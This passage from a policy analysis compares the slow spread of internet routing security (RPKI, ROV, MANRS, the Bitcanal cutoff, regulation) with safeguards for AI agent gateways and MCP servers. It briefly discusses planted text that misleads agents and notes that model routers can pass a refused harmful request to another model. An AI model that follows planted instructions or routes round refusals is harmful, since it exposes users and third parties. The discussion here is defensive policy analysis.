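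| Paying an invoice | Hold the payment until the check returns | A late payment is usually easier to put right than a false one |
| Changing a production system | Refuse agents, but give named people an emergency route | A bad change can affect every customer, but the company may need a change to end the outage |

The calendar default is safe only if the gateway also blocks the agent from sending anything outside the company during the outage. Otherwise, the agent could read a confidential entry while the check was down and pass it on. If the gateway has lost its record of what an agent has read, it should treat the agent as having read something confidential.

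An emergency route for production systems must not depend on the gateway, because the gateway may be what needs repair. Cooper and colleagues warn of a similar problem in RPKI, where a network may need a ROA to reach the repository that stores that ROA. Müller-Brus and colleagues found that 40 of the 90 repositories they could examine distributed ROAs for some of their own addresses. To keep an emergency route from becoming a permanent bypass, a company could limit it to a few people, make its credentials expire within an hour and notify someone of every use.

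### Reducing the damage

Short-lived credentials make stolen secrets less useful. If a hotel key works for ten minutes and only for one booking, a thief who takes the gateway's logs the next day can't use it. This would largely have contained the harm from LiteLLM's logging flaw. It would do less against malware like October's, which ran inside the gateway's environment and could have collected new credentials as they arrived. The service that issues the credentials is also a new chokepoint. If it fails, agents lose access within minutes, and an attacker who controls it can create credentials at will.

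Separating the rules from the software that enforces them limits the damage if an attacker takes over one sidecar, because that sidecar cannot change the rules for other agents. It does not protect against a false rule from the central source, because every sidecar will apply it. In the Orange attack, routers around the world similarly enforced the false ROAs, although the intruder never touched another network's routers.

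A company can therefore treat a sudden, large change in the rules as suspicious. After its repositories went empty, RIPE NCC promised automatic stops between the stages of its publishing process. Amazon reportedly goes further and doesn't treat a route as invalid if doing so would shift a large amount of traffic, which kept its connection to Orange working during the attack. benjojo advises against copying this, because the exception is complex and could let a damaging hijack through. An agent gateway would be safer keeping the old rule until a person has reviewed the new one than ignoring a rule already in force.

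Several gateways can also check the same call, and the benefit depends on how many of them must approve it. The comparison below assumes that each gateway is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Time without service per year | Gateways an attacker must control to approve a harmful call |
|---|---|---|
| One gateway | 8.8 hours | 1 |
| Two, and both must approve | 17.5 hours | 2 |
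| Two, and either can approve | 32 seconds | 1 |
| Three, and any two must approve | 95 seconds | 2 |

The last arrangement looks best, but these figures leave out its drawbacks. Every tool has to require two approvals. If all three gateways read the whole message, an attacker who wants the client's name needs to control only one of them, so adding gateways makes information easier to steal. The gateways must also be different enough to fail separately. In the ARIN case, the fault affected only some validators because networks use different software. Three gateways that had all installed LiteLLM's October release would have failed together.

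Public logs of changes to the central rules could expose misuse. *From the Consent of the Routed* (Heilman, Cooper and colleagues) proposes tools that detect changes to RPKI and make them visible, to discourage authorities from using it to take addresses offline. Public archives also let Madory reconstruct the Orange attack minute by minute. Orange could have used the same records as a warning, since the first harmful ROAs appeared at 09:42, more than four hours before the main outage. An alert on any new ROA would have stood out because the account had never published one before.

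Companies would be reluctant to publish an agent gateway's rules in full, since the rules could reveal clients, suppliers and gaps in protection. A company could instead give the full log to an outside auditor and publish only fingerprints of the entries, like those in Fatmi's log, so that the auditor could detect whether any entry was later changed. The log would still have to exclude credentials, and someone would have to read it soon enough to reverse a bad change.

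## Why routing security took decades to spread

RPKI protects traffic only if address holders sign ROAs and other networks reject routes that conflict with them. Both steps are voluntary. Almost 30 years after researchers first proposed a secure version of BGP, most routes have ROAs, but few networks appear to do their own filtering.

### From the first proposal to a majority

- 1997: Researchers proposed S-BGP, in which every network signs the routes it passes on, according to Gill, Goldberg and Schapira (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*.
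- 2012: The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, standardized RPKI. The standard for ROV followed in 2013, and BGPsec, which works much like S-BGP, in 2017.
- Early 2022: About a third of routes had ROAs, Madory reports.
- 1 May 2024: ROAs covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time. IPv6 had passed this mark late the year before.
- February 2026: The share of IPv4 routes with a valid ROA reached 60.3%, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026).
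- 29 June 2026: ROAs covered 67.4% of routes in a count by Hurricane Electric, which Ipregistry cites. The count included about 1.58 million routes, so it presumably combines IPv4 and IPv6.

One later count, however, shows a decline. RIPE's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) for 14 February, based on a router in Japan, found valid ROAs for 59% of IPv4 routes. The October edition on RIPE's mailing list put the share at 55%. The number of valid routes had fallen by almost 19,000, even though China had signed many routes in the meantime. Neither edition explains the fall. Incomplete RPKI data at that router would explain it, but this is only a guess.

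### Routes, addresses and networks

"Coverage" can mean the share of routes or the share of addresses, and APNIC Labs' *ROA data by Country (%)* (2025) reports both. A /12 and a /24 each count as one route, but the /12 contains as many addresses as 4,096 /24s. A large carrier that has not signed its biggest blocks therefore lowers the address figure much more than the route figure.

*ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) found that ROAs covered 55.8% of IPv4 prefixes and 51.5% of announced addresses in April 2025. Coverage was 79% of prefixes and 56% of addresses among internet providers, and 74% of prefixes and 89% of addresses among hosting companies. By the end of 2025, ROAs covered 1.82 billion different IPv4 addresses, 10% more than a year earlier, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

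Adoption looks higher when measured by traffic. When ROAs came to cover half of IPv4 routes in 2024, 70.3% of the traffic Madory measured was going to valid routes, because several large content companies and consumer internet providers had signed ROAs early.

These figures don't measure how many networks reject invalid routes. Signing is public, but filtering happens inside a network, so researchers have to infer it. Chung's *RoVista+* describes a method in which researchers announce a test address block from their own network and publish a correct ROA for it. They then give one validator a different ROA, which makes the route invalid for any network that relies on that validator. If a network can no longer reach the block, either that network or one of its providers is filtering.

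Timing helps show whether a network filters routes itself or its provider does it. When a provider filters, its customers lose the route at the same moment, while networks that filter for themselves lose it at different times because they refresh their data on different schedules. In a test of the validator that Comcast uses, 94 networks lost the route together, so Comcast was evidently filtering for them.

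Chung's team measured 21,827 networks and found that 2,942 of them, or 13.5%, had protection. Only 1,127, or 5.2% of the total, did their own filtering. APNIC's figure for February 2026 is 26.6%, but that is a share of measurement points rather than networks.

Hermoso, in *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*, gives both shares by region for the same month.

| Registry | IPv4 routes with a valid ROA | Measurement points protected by ROV |
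|---|---|---|
| RIPE NCC | 74.1% | 35.3% |
| LACNIC | 66.6% | 13.9% |
| AFRINIC | 56.6% | 27.4% |
| APNIC | 55.5% | 13.2% |
| ARIN | 52.5% | 61.3% |
| World | 60.3% | 26.6% |

ARIN's region has the lowest signing rate and the highest filtering rate. The two rates can also differ sharply within a single country. Thailand had valid ROAs for 88% of its IPv4 routes but a filtering rate of 0.3%. Foreign networks that filter can protect Thai addresses from hijacks, but people in Thailand remain exposed to false routes for addresses elsewhere.

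### Why signing ran ahead of filtering

A small address holder with a simple network can create a ROA by filling in a form on its registry's website. Other networks then do the work of rejecting false routes to its addresses. Those networks have to run validators, configure their routers and answer complaints when someone's outdated ROA makes a legitimate site unreachable. APNIC reports that operators put off this filtering because they fear losing traffic, have old systems for setting up customers, or haven't checked all their customers' routes.

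The following table uses invented numbers to show how this affects a network's decision.

| Action | Cost to the network | Benefit to the network | Benefit to others | Network's own gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a ROA | 1 | 4 | 1 | +3 | +4 |
| Filter invalid routes | 4 | 2 | 6 | −2 | +4 |

The internet as a whole gains equally from signing and filtering, but a network that considers only its own gain will sign and not filter. Filtering does benefit the network somewhat by keeping its customers from sending data to an impostor, and Madory gives this as a reason to filter. But a small network whose provider already filters gets much of that benefit without filtering itself.

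The calculation differs for a large provider because many of the "others" are its paying customers. If it could recover half of their benefit, for example by keeping customers who would otherwise leave, its own gain would rise from −2 to +1. Large providers therefore have more reason to filter than small networks.

Signing and filtering are also of little use without each other, so the first networks to do either got little in return. Filters still accept routes that have no ROA. One operator on the NANOG (2026) mailing list estimated that rejecting them would require ROAs for more than 95% of prefixes and was still years away.

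### Could competition drive adoption?

Gill and colleagues asked whether networks would adopt path security, such as S-BGP, even if none of them cared about security. They simulated about 36,000 networks under these assumptions:

- Internet providers want to carry more traffic for paying customers and have no other motive.
- A network still prefers cheaper and shorter routes, but if two are equally good, it picks the secure one.
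- A route counts as secure only if every network on it has adopted the system.
- Networks with no customers of their own, about 85% of the total, get a light version from their providers. They sign their own routes but don't check anyone else's.
- Governments or industry groups persuade a few networks to go first.

In each round, a provider compares its current customer traffic, u, with the traffic it expects if it changes its decision, u′. It changes if:

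u′ > (1 + θ) × u

The threshold θ represents the cost of the change. If θ is 5%, a provider that carries 1,000 units of traffic adopts only if it expects to carry more than 1,050 after adopting.

In one example from the simulation, two providers, AS8359 and AS13789, offer equally good routes to the same small customer to Sprint, a backbone company that already uses path security. AS8359 carries the traffic at first because an arbitrary rule breaks the tie in its favor. AS13789 then adopts path security and sets it up for the customer, so Sprint switches to AS13789. By the fourth round, AS8359 has lost 3% of its original traffic across all destinations and adopts path security too. Its traffic jumps to more than 125% of the original level, then falls back as its other rivals do the same.

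The main simulation set θ at 5% and started with ten adopters: five content companies, including Google and Facebook, and five large backbone providers. By the end, 85% of networks had adopted path security and 65% of paths were secure. About 20% of internet providers never adopted it because they faced no competition for their customers' traffic. Providers that didn't adopt it lost an average of 13% of their original traffic.

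The result depends heavily on cost. With θ at 50%, even 200 well-connected starters brought in only 53% of networks, and 96% of those were small networks using the light version. Some providers also had a reason to switch security off. In the simulation, an Indian provider received Akamai's traffic through a company it paid. When it turned off path security, the traffic arrived through one of its paying customers instead. At least 10% of providers could have a similar incentive for at least one destination.

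Randy Bush, a network engineer, called the economic model "overly naive". He argued that traffic between providers often costs more than it earns, and that networks would adopt BGP security for the sake of security. He thought the biggest obstacle was that RPKI would give the registries power over their routing. Goldberg and Schapira replied in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (Goldberg 2011) that the strategy requires only that most providers earn some of their revenue from customer traffic. The paper itself says the model cannot predict what will happen in practice.

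The plan is untested, since BGPsec remains essentially undeployed and the ten early adopters never appeared. Lychev and colleagues found that path security adds little protection when operators rank it below cost and path length, so the tie-breaking rule that makes adoption easy would also have limited BGPsec's value. The spread of ROV does not test the model either, because ROV removes false routes and does not give a provider a better route to sell. The advice to start with a few very well-connected networks has held up better.

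### What moved adoption

Filtering made its largest gains when big transit networks adopted it. By 2022, all but two of the largest backbone providers were rejecting invalid routes from at least some of their neighbors, and each of these providers can protect hundreds of smaller networks that take no action themselves. Some cloud companies have also put pressure on address holders. Amazon and Google, according to Gouda and colleagues, require a ROA from customers who want to use their own addresses in the cloud. This gives customers who need the service an immediate reason to sign, even if hijacks seem unlikely.

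Signing can spread quickly when a few large holders act. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) reports that Indonesia's ROA coverage rose from 66% to 91% in three months, but filtering was only about 22% afterward. APNIC credits coordinated technical action for the rise but gives few details.

China's increase was larger. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after the national registry began publishing ROAs for the main carriers. The registry's entries in the table that routers use grew from 2,336 to 95,535, with almost 20,000 of them coming from a single ROA for China Mobile's backbone. Coverage across the Asia-Pacific region rose from 55% to 77%. Kentik doesn't explain the timing, but the work began before the June hijacks of Chinese carriers, so those attacks did not prompt it.

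Gouda and colleagues had identified this concentration a year earlier. They looked for unsigned prefixes that should be easy to sign because the holder had already activated RPKI, had not passed the addresses to a customer and was not announcing smaller blocks within them. These made up 47% of unsigned IPv4 prefixes and 71% of unsigned IPv6 prefixes. If the ten organizations with the most of these prefixes had signed them, coverage would have risen from 57.3% to 61.2% in IPv4 and from 63.4% to 75.3% in IPv6. China Mobile had the most in both.

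Seven of the ten organizations on the IPv4 list had issued ROAs before, so ignorance of the system does not explain most of the delay. Ignorance may matter more among universities and government bodies, which had signed 27% and 21% of their prefixes, respectively.

Signing is also harder for some holders than the payoff table suggests. A large provider may have passed parts of a block to hundreds of customers, and signing the whole block first could invalidate their routes, so it is safer to sign the smallest blocks first. Several of the largest providers told Gouda and colleagues that coordinating with customers slowed them down, and some contracts leave it to the customer to request the ROA. A few networks signed most of their addresses, kept them signed for months or years, and then let coverage fall almost to zero. The researchers suspect that some of them failed to renew expired ROAs.

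North America has had legal obstacles on both sides. Many American organizations received addresses before today's registries existed and must sign an agreement with ARIN before they can create ROAs through it. The US Defense Department and other federal bodies with large holdings had not signed by April 2025. But the region's share of valid IPv4 routes rose by about ten percentage points over the following year, so the obstacle evidently does not affect every holder.

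Networks that want to use ARIN's records to filter must accept a different agreement, with a strong clause protecting ARIN from liability, and some refuse. Madory compared two deliberately invalid test routes and found that the one with an ARIN ROA spread slightly further than the one with a RIPE NCC ROA, probably for this reason. ARIN's region still has the highest filtering rate in the world. The agreement's main effect may be to make ARIN's ROAs slightly less useful to the people who sign them.

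### Other slow upgrades

Bucknall and colleagues find the same pattern in other internet protocols. All the technical pieces of HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, existed by 2000. Payment-card rules made it normal for purchases, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default. The certificates it requires cost money, and even people with technical knowledge found the setup difficult.

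HTTPS became widespread after Let's Encrypt offered free certificates with a simpler setup, browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016. In the payoff table, free certificates lowered the cost of adoption, and the warnings made doing nothing worse for website owners. ROV has no equally visible warning. Cloudflare runs a site where people can test whether their provider filters invalid routes, but they have to seek it out.

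DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records so a computer can detect a false answer like those in the 2018 MyEtherWallet theft. It dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. As with RPKI, one party has to sign the records and another has to check the signatures. IPv6 became a standard in 1998 and reaches only about half of internet users, largely because it is incompatible with IPv4. It is a weaker comparison because its main purpose is to provide more addresses, but it shows how long a working upgrade can take to spread when early adopters pay to support both versions.

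### Whether agent protocols will be different

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP could build up a similar security debt, and much faster. Each of its more than 70,000 possible servers makes the protocol harder to change later. They give two examples of compatibility getting in the way of security, but do not claim to have shown that such a debt already exists.

MCP's maintainers adopted dynamic client registration, an automatic sign-up method, in March 2025. In the November 2025 specification, they preferred a replacement but kept the old method for compatibility. They agreed on a better method in eight months but could not remove the old one as quickly.

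The other example is a dispute over MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits pass the launch command in a program's settings to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can alter those settings may be able to run other software on the machine. One proposed fix would have allowed a program to launch only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP's design treats these settings as trusted, so each application's developers are responsible for protecting them. Anthropic later clarified this in MCP's security policy.

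Anthropic's position reasonably describes how the software works, since many programs accept their own settings without checking them. The fix would also have broken the launch process for every existing local server until its developer published the required description. But leaving the check to each developer resembles the early approach to BGP, which left filtering to each operator and had uneven results.

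Agent software has one clear advantage over BGP: a few companies control the most widely used agents and development kits, much as a few companies control the main browsers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free tools that scan and certify MCP servers, official kits that warn users about unverified servers by default, and requirements from governments or large companies. A new default in an official kit could reach every developer who updates it, without 80,000 separate networks having to agree. ROV filtering, by contrast, started out off by default, and each operator had to turn it on. But the launch dispute shows that a company able to change a default may decide not to, and servers whose developers never update will keep the old behavior.

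A more serious difference is that from 2013 network operators had a short, exact rule for rejecting false origins, and the remaining problem was getting people to use it. Agents have no comparable rule for rejecting planted text that misleads a model. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that many agent risks have no robust technical solution and that several important protections are not yet in the protocol. They add that frequent model updates make the remaining risk harder to predict, although an update may also make a model more resistant. Requiring servers to be certified would do little good if nobody knew what a safe server had to do.

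The history of RPKI is therefore most useful for the parts of agent security that already have workable methods, such as authentication, short-lived credentials and signed software. Many live MCP servers still require no authentication, and better defaults could reduce their number without new research. Better defaults cannot solve the problem of judging what a request is for, because it does not yet have a workable method.

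Companies that run agents also have mixed incentives. A company that stops its agents from leaking its own data gets most of the benefit, like an address holder that signs a ROA. If it stops them from breaking into other organizations' systems, it pays for the check but much of the benefit goes to others, as with ROV. Companies are likely to spend too little on protecting others unless someone makes them pay for the damage.

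## How network operators make and enforce rules

Several kinds of organization each control part of internet routing, and none governs it worldwide. Only exchange points and transit providers can quickly stop a network's false routes from spreading.

| Body | What it decides | What it can do about a hijacker |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | How protocols such as BGP work | Publish safer protocols |
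| Regional registry | Who holds which addresses and AS numbers | End its contract with the network, if its policies allow |
| Operator group, such as NANOG in North America | Nothing binding | Spread evidence and advice |
| Exchange point, a site where networks connect to swap traffic directly | Who may connect, and on what conditions | Disconnect the network |
| Transit provider | Whose routes to accept and pass on | Reject the routes or drop the customer |

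### Rough consensus and a lottery

The IETF has no formal members and does not vote on its standards. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and comment on a draft. The group's chair then judges whether the group has reached rough consensus, meaning it has addressed every serious technical objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. One sound objection can hold up a draft that a hundred people support. In meetings, chairs have traditionally asked people to hum for or against an option, because nobody can count a hum as a vote. Anyone who thinks the chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal.

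A nominating committee chooses most of the IETF's leaders. Each year a lottery picks the committee's ten voting members from volunteers who have recently taken part, for example by attending three of the last five meetings. The lottery uses public numbers that nobody can predict, so anyone can check the result by repeating the calculation. Twenty qualified participants can petition to recall a leader. A separate committee then investigates, and removal requires three-quarters of the votes cast.

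People take part in the IETF as individuals, but many work for equipment makers and large internet companies, which pay for their time and travel. Critics complain that these employees dominate. No employer may have more than two people on the nominating committee. This limit stops one company from choosing the leaders, but it doesn't help a small operator that can't spare anyone for three meetings a year. The IETF cannot make anyone use its standards, as BGPsec shows.

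### A voluntary code for routing security

A group of operators also started their own code, Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), in 2014. It now has separate programs for network operators, exchange points, cloud and content-delivery companies, and equipment makers. In *Mind Your MANRS*, Du, Testart and colleagues (2022) say the code is needed because of the same poor incentives, costs and legal obstacles that have slowed RPKI.

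The program for network operators has three required actions:

- Check customers' announcements and stop incorrect ones from spreading.
- Keep contact details up to date, so that other operators can report problems.
- Register the routes the network intends to announce, either in RPKI or in the Internet Routing Registry (IRR), a set of older databases with looser checks.

The program also recommends blocking packets with false source addresses, which cloud and content-delivery companies must do.

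Du and colleagues checked members' conduct against public routing data from May 2022. An announcement conformed if it was valid in RPKI or matched an IRR record. It failed if it was invalid in RPKI, or if RPKI had no record of it and the IRR record contradicted it. For registration, a network's score was the share of its own announcements that conformed. A network with 184 conforming announcements out of 200 scores 92%, which is enough for an internet provider, which needs 90%, but not for a cloud company, which needs 100%.

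By this test, 95% of the networks in the operators' program and 18 of the 21 in the cloud program met the registration rule. The test is fairly easy to pass, since conforming announcements covered 87.2% of non-members' address space, compared with 97.6% of members'. The gap was wider for RPKI, where members had signed 58.2% of their address space and other networks 30.2%. Careful networks may be more likely to join, so membership may not have caused this difference. Du and colleagues attribute much of the recent rise among members to the new cloud program, which brought in companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare.

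Filtering is harder to judge. MANRS had set no pass mark, so Du and colleagues used the strictest possible one, passing a network only if it spread no nonconforming routes from its direct customers.

| Size of member network | Members | Members that passed on any routes | Of these, members with no nonconforming routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 2 customers) | 451 | 104 | 101 |
| Medium (3 to 180 customers) | 319 | 307 | 200 |
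| Large (more than 180 customers) | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Du and colleagues report that over 83% of members met the filtering rule, but this includes networks that passed on no routes and so could not fail. Without them, the share is 301 out of 435, or 69%. The result for large networks overstates the problem, because one bad route among thousands is enough to fail. In the median large member, 2.5% of customer routes did not conform, and all 24 large members were below 15%, while the worst large nonmember reached 41.4%. The method may also overstate how well some networks filter, because a network got credit for filtering even if another network had removed the false route before it arrived.

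A company can also join with only some of its networks. Du and colleagues found 117 member organizations that announced addresses from networks they had not enrolled, including eight that announced all their addresses from unenrolled networks. In several companies that the researchers examined closely, most of the unenrolled networks followed the rules anyway, so leaving networks out wasn't always a way of hiding bad practice.

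Enforcement was weak. The Internet Society, the nonprofit that then hosted MANRS, sent members private monthly reports and declined to name those that fell short. Du and colleagues contacted six large members that had broken the registration rule. Five replied, and two corrected their announcements. Representatives of two of the five didn't know the monthly reports existed, although the researchers may have reached the wrong people. *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023) reports that 85% of members met both the filtering and registration rules that November.

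SIDN Labs, the research arm of the Dutch domain registry, reports that the Global Cyber Alliance, another nonprofit, now runs the secretariat. The lab has also built a prototype for testing participants more rigorously and found no major obstacle to using such tests on real networks. A steering committee oversees the code. In 2022 it had nine members and could recommend suspending or expelling participants that fell below the minimum (MANRS, 2022).

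MANRS's *Call to Action* reports that members surveyed in early 2026 said the code was still relevant but needed more precise wording and stronger auditing. *MANRS Development Process Proposal* (Hilliard, 2026) announced to members that the committee had opened a review of the operators' program in April. Members therefore still could not easily tell, or show others, whether they complied, a weakness in the program that Du and colleagues had found four years earlier.

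### How operators cut off Bitcanal

A network suspended from MANRS loses standing but stays connected to the internet. In 2018, operators went further and disconnected Bitcanal, a Portuguese hosting company. For years, researchers had traced hijacked address blocks to the company, which apparently sold or leased them to spammers. The blocks were useful because their previous holders had good reputations and so were not on spam blocklists. Many had belonged to defunct businesses, but one belonged to the Texas attorney general's office, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018).

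APNIC's *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* (2018), which Madory wrote, gives most of the sequence:

- **25 June:** Ronald Guilmette, an independent security researcher, described Bitcanal's latest hijacks on the NANOG mailing list and asked why its transit providers still carried them.
- **By 6 July:** GTT and then Cogent, two large transit providers, dropped Bitcanal. It reconnected through the Belgian carrier BICS, which also dropped it after learning of its record.
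- **5 and 6 July:** Bitcanal's addresses stopped responding at LINX, the London exchange point, and then at FranceIX, as Paseka (2018), in *AS3266*, observed. The Amsterdam exchange also removed it around this time.
- **9 July:** Hurricane Electric stopped exchanging traffic with Bitcanal directly.
- **10 July:** IP Telecom, a Portuguese provider, ended its service, which left Bitcanal effectively cut off from the global internet.

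This took 15 days from Guilmette's message, but at least four years from the Texas hijack in 2014. Bitcanal's conduct was known during those years. Spamhaus' *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* counts 103 entries related to the company on the anti-spam group's blocklist, going back to 2014. The difference in 2018 was that Guilmette named the providers and presented the evidence on a mailing list that their engineers and competitors read.

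GTT and Cogent could also easily check Guilmette's claims, because a hijack has to spread to be useful and so leaves a record in public routing archives. Bitcanal bought transit from only a handful of companies, so few had to act, and they lost little business by dropping such a small customer. Nobody could have punished Verizon in the same way for its part in the 2019 leak, because any network that cut off Verizon would have cut off its own customers from Verizon's.

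Shared norms then kept Bitcanal from changing providers. In *AS3266*, Snijders (2018) urged everyone involved to consider no longer selling services to well-known hijackers. Some of Bitcanal's routes moved to Meerfarbig, another hosting company, which dropped them as soon as it learned where its new customer had come from. Neither Meerfarbig nor BICS was legally required to act.

Even so, cooperation was patchy. The German exchange DE-CIX had reportedly expelled Bitcanal the year before, but the other exchanges apparently didn't know, much as OpenRouter's rivals could not learn which providers it had removed. Several exchanges had kept no routing records that they could use to check a complaint. *AS3266* (Schiller, 2018) quotes Mike Hammett, a network consultant who asked for an authoritative list of offenders with evidence and assumed that none existed. Madory argues that exchanges share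 responsibility for what members do with their connections and should consider removing a known hijacker even if the abuse took place elsewhere.

The ban also had gaps. In *AS3266*, hugge found that Bitcanal's last few routes were reaching the rest of the internet through Cogent, which had already dropped Bitcanal as a customer but was carrying the routes for another customer, IP Telecom. A provider that ends a contract therefore also has to filter its other customers' announcements. Routed Solutions, a network that listed Bitcanal as its administrative contact, lost its connection too but got at least one address block back online through another provider.

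Bitcanal did not get a hearing either. Its owner, Joao Silveira, blamed one or two customers and told KrebsOnSecurity that "this public trial and conviction will not solve the prefix hijacking matter". His explanation is hard to believe given the record, but an innocent company would have had no more chance to appeal than he did.

### The proposal to make hijacking a violation

RIPE NCC also officially recognized Bitcanal's company as an address broker. The day after the final disconnection, Guilmette (2018), in *Bitcanal*, asked whom to contact to have the company's broker agreement terminated. In a reply to Guilmette, Titley, who chaired the registry's board, wrote that the registry had canceled two broker agreements, in cases where the brokers had sent spam to contacts in its database. The registry could act when someone broke its terms, but none of its policies defined hijacking as a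 violation.

Proposal 2019-03 would have changed this. RIPE, an open community, makes address policy for the region, and RIPE NCC, a membership association, carries it out. In the first version, which RIPE (2019) published in March, outside experts would judge each reported hijack and the registry's board would ratify the result. It covered hijacks even when both parties were outside the region. A revision in April dropped that, took the board out of the decision and added more protection for the accused:

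1. A network that held the hijacked addresses or had received the false route would file a report. The accused network could respond.
2. At least three experts, whom the registry would choose at random and keep anonymous, would have six weeks to decide whether the hijack was deliberate. They had to be unanimous.
3. The accused would have four weeks to object, and the experts two weeks to consider the objections.
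4. After publication, the accused would have two weeks to appeal. A different panel would have four weeks to decide, again unanimously.
5. The experts would ratify the violation after a two-week public consultation.

A contested case could therefore take 18 weeks, plus the consultation if it did not overlap with the appeal. A network would not have lost its membership for one violation, but it could have for repeated ones. The half-dozen companies that cut off Bitcanal took 15 days to do so, and many hijacks last only minutes.

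Supporters argued that hijacking defeats the purpose of a registry, since a record of who holds an address is worth little if others can use it freely. They saw the rule as necessary self-regulation because RPKI and MANRS were still not used widely enough. When opponents objected that RIPE NCC was not the "routing police", supporters replied that the registry would not tell anyone how to route traffic but should be free to refuse contracts to persistent hijackers. Published judgments would also have helped other networks decide whom to connect to, which is what Hammett had asked for.

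Opponents feared that an honest mistake could count as a violation, and some thought one wrongful accusation was worse than letting a hundred hijackers escape. *2019-03 and over-reach*, a message to the RIPE community, objects that anyone dishonest enough to hijack persistently could cheaply register a new company and carry on. This seems right about determined criminals, though the new company would still need a provider willing to connect it.

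RIPE NCC's analysis, published with the revised text (RIPE, 2019), raised further problems. The registry saw itself as a publisher of information with no direct influence over traffic, but the policy would have made it carry out experts' judgments. RIPE NCC expected deliberate intent to be clear in only a few cases, so experts would often have to rely on assumptions, which could expose them to claims for reputational damage. A public monitoring site had listed about 400 possible hijacks involving the registry's AS numbers in six months. If victims had reported them all, reviewing each case with three experts would have required about 1,200 assignments, before any appeals.

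The board concluded that the proposal would expose the association to "unacceptable liability risks" and that the board probably could not let it take effect even if the community accepted it. The proposers could not resolve this concern and withdrew the proposal on 2 October 2019 (Schmidt, 2019, *2019-03 Policy Proposal Withdrawn*). A similar AFRINIC proposal, *Provisions for Resource Hijacking*, expired, and supporters of a North American version had to petition for it after ARIN's advisory council left it off the agenda.

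Concern about registries' power predated the proposal. In 2011, the internet governance scholars Milton Mueller and Brenden Kuerbis described RPKI as a new hierarchy in a system where operators had been largely independent. But 2019-03 failed mainly over liability. A transit provider can drop a customer on strong suspicion, as a business decision under its own contract. A registry that publishes a finding of deliberate misconduct needs proof, procedures and insurance, because the finding could affect the accused network's dealings with everyone else.

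### What governments require

Governments have more authority than a registry to impose such duties, but the US government has not yet used its authority. On 6 June 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed that every broadband provider write a plan for securing its BGP routing. The FCC (2024) announced that all five commissioners had approved the proposal. Providers would have to describe their progress in signing ROAs and filtering invalid routes. Nine of the largest, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, would file their plans confidentially and publish data every quarter. Smaller providers would show their plans to the FCC on request.

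The FCC's *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024) set no common technical standard or deadline. The FCC intended to judge each provider against that provider's own plan. The FCC also found that valid route origin authorizations (ROAs) covered less than 1% of the traffic from the federal government's networks, which left the government in a weak position to criticize the industry.

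Operators' allies objected before the FCC published its proposal. In April, Morris and Polk (2024) warned on behalf of the Internet Society, in *The US FCC Signals a Dangerous New Course on BGP Security*, that regulating routing security "could have a catastrophic impact on the Internet". That seems too strong for the reporting duty the FCC then proposed, which leaves providers free to choose their filters. The fear would be more reasonable if many governments began to prescribe conflicting routing rules.

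The FCC based its BGP proposal mainly on Title II of the Communications Act, which lets it regulate telecommunications services. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules and held that broadband is an "information service" outside Title II, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). The case was not about BGP, but it removed the proposal's main legal basis. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), from August, still lists the proposal as a long-term item with its next action undetermined. The last step it records is a public notice from September 2024.

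The White House had tried a softer approach that same month, when its cyber director published a plan to encourage routing security and set up a working group with industry. Friedman (2024) reports in *FCC provides details on participation in routing security working group* that the FCC limited its role in the group because it had a proposal pending.

The European Union has gone further with a 2024 regulation under NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive. The regulation requires cloud, data-center, content-delivery and DNS companies, among others, to apply best practices for internet routing security. The directive requires member states to set the maximum fine for the most important companies at no less than 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the regulation doesn't cover ordinary internet providers, which are often best placed to stop a customer's false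 route. They have only the directive's general duty to manage security risks. The regulation also doesn't define the best practices, so regulators will probably have to enforce it using the standards and codes that operators have written for themselves.

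## Who could set and enforce rules for agent routing

Bitcanal lost its connection because the few companies that carried its routes all refused to continue. Several kinds of organization could similarly refuse to handle an AI agent's requests. They differ in how much they know about a request, what they can block and how easily a customer could go elsewhere.

| Who could check | What it can see | What it can refuse | How easily a customer can leave |
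|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts and answers, if it hosts the model | An answer or an account | Easily, if another model does the job |
| Cloud company | Accounts, machines and connections, plus contents if the customer uses its gateway | Network access, computing power or the whole account | With difficulty, because data and software have to move too |
| Gateway or model-router firm | Requests that pass through its own servers, but usually not those of customers who run the software themselves | A request, a model or an inference provider | Easily from a router, less easily from a gateway that holds the customer's rules and keys |
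| Protocol maintainers | The specification and its code, but no traffic | A change to the protocol | With difficulty, because most tools use the same format |
| Tool registry | Packages, descriptions and publishers' accounts, but not how agents use the tools | A listing | Easily, by installing the tool from another source |
| Deploying firm | The whole task, up to the firm's boundary | Any action that its own systems control | Employees can turn to private agents |
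| Government | What companies report and what the law lets it demand | A product or practice, usually after the fact | By moving abroad, at the cost of the local market |

A developer whose model refuses harmful requests may lose customers without preventing the harm, because a model router can send a refused request to another developer's model. Cloud companies have more leverage over their customers, because a business that keeps its data, agents and gateway with one of them cannot switch quickly.

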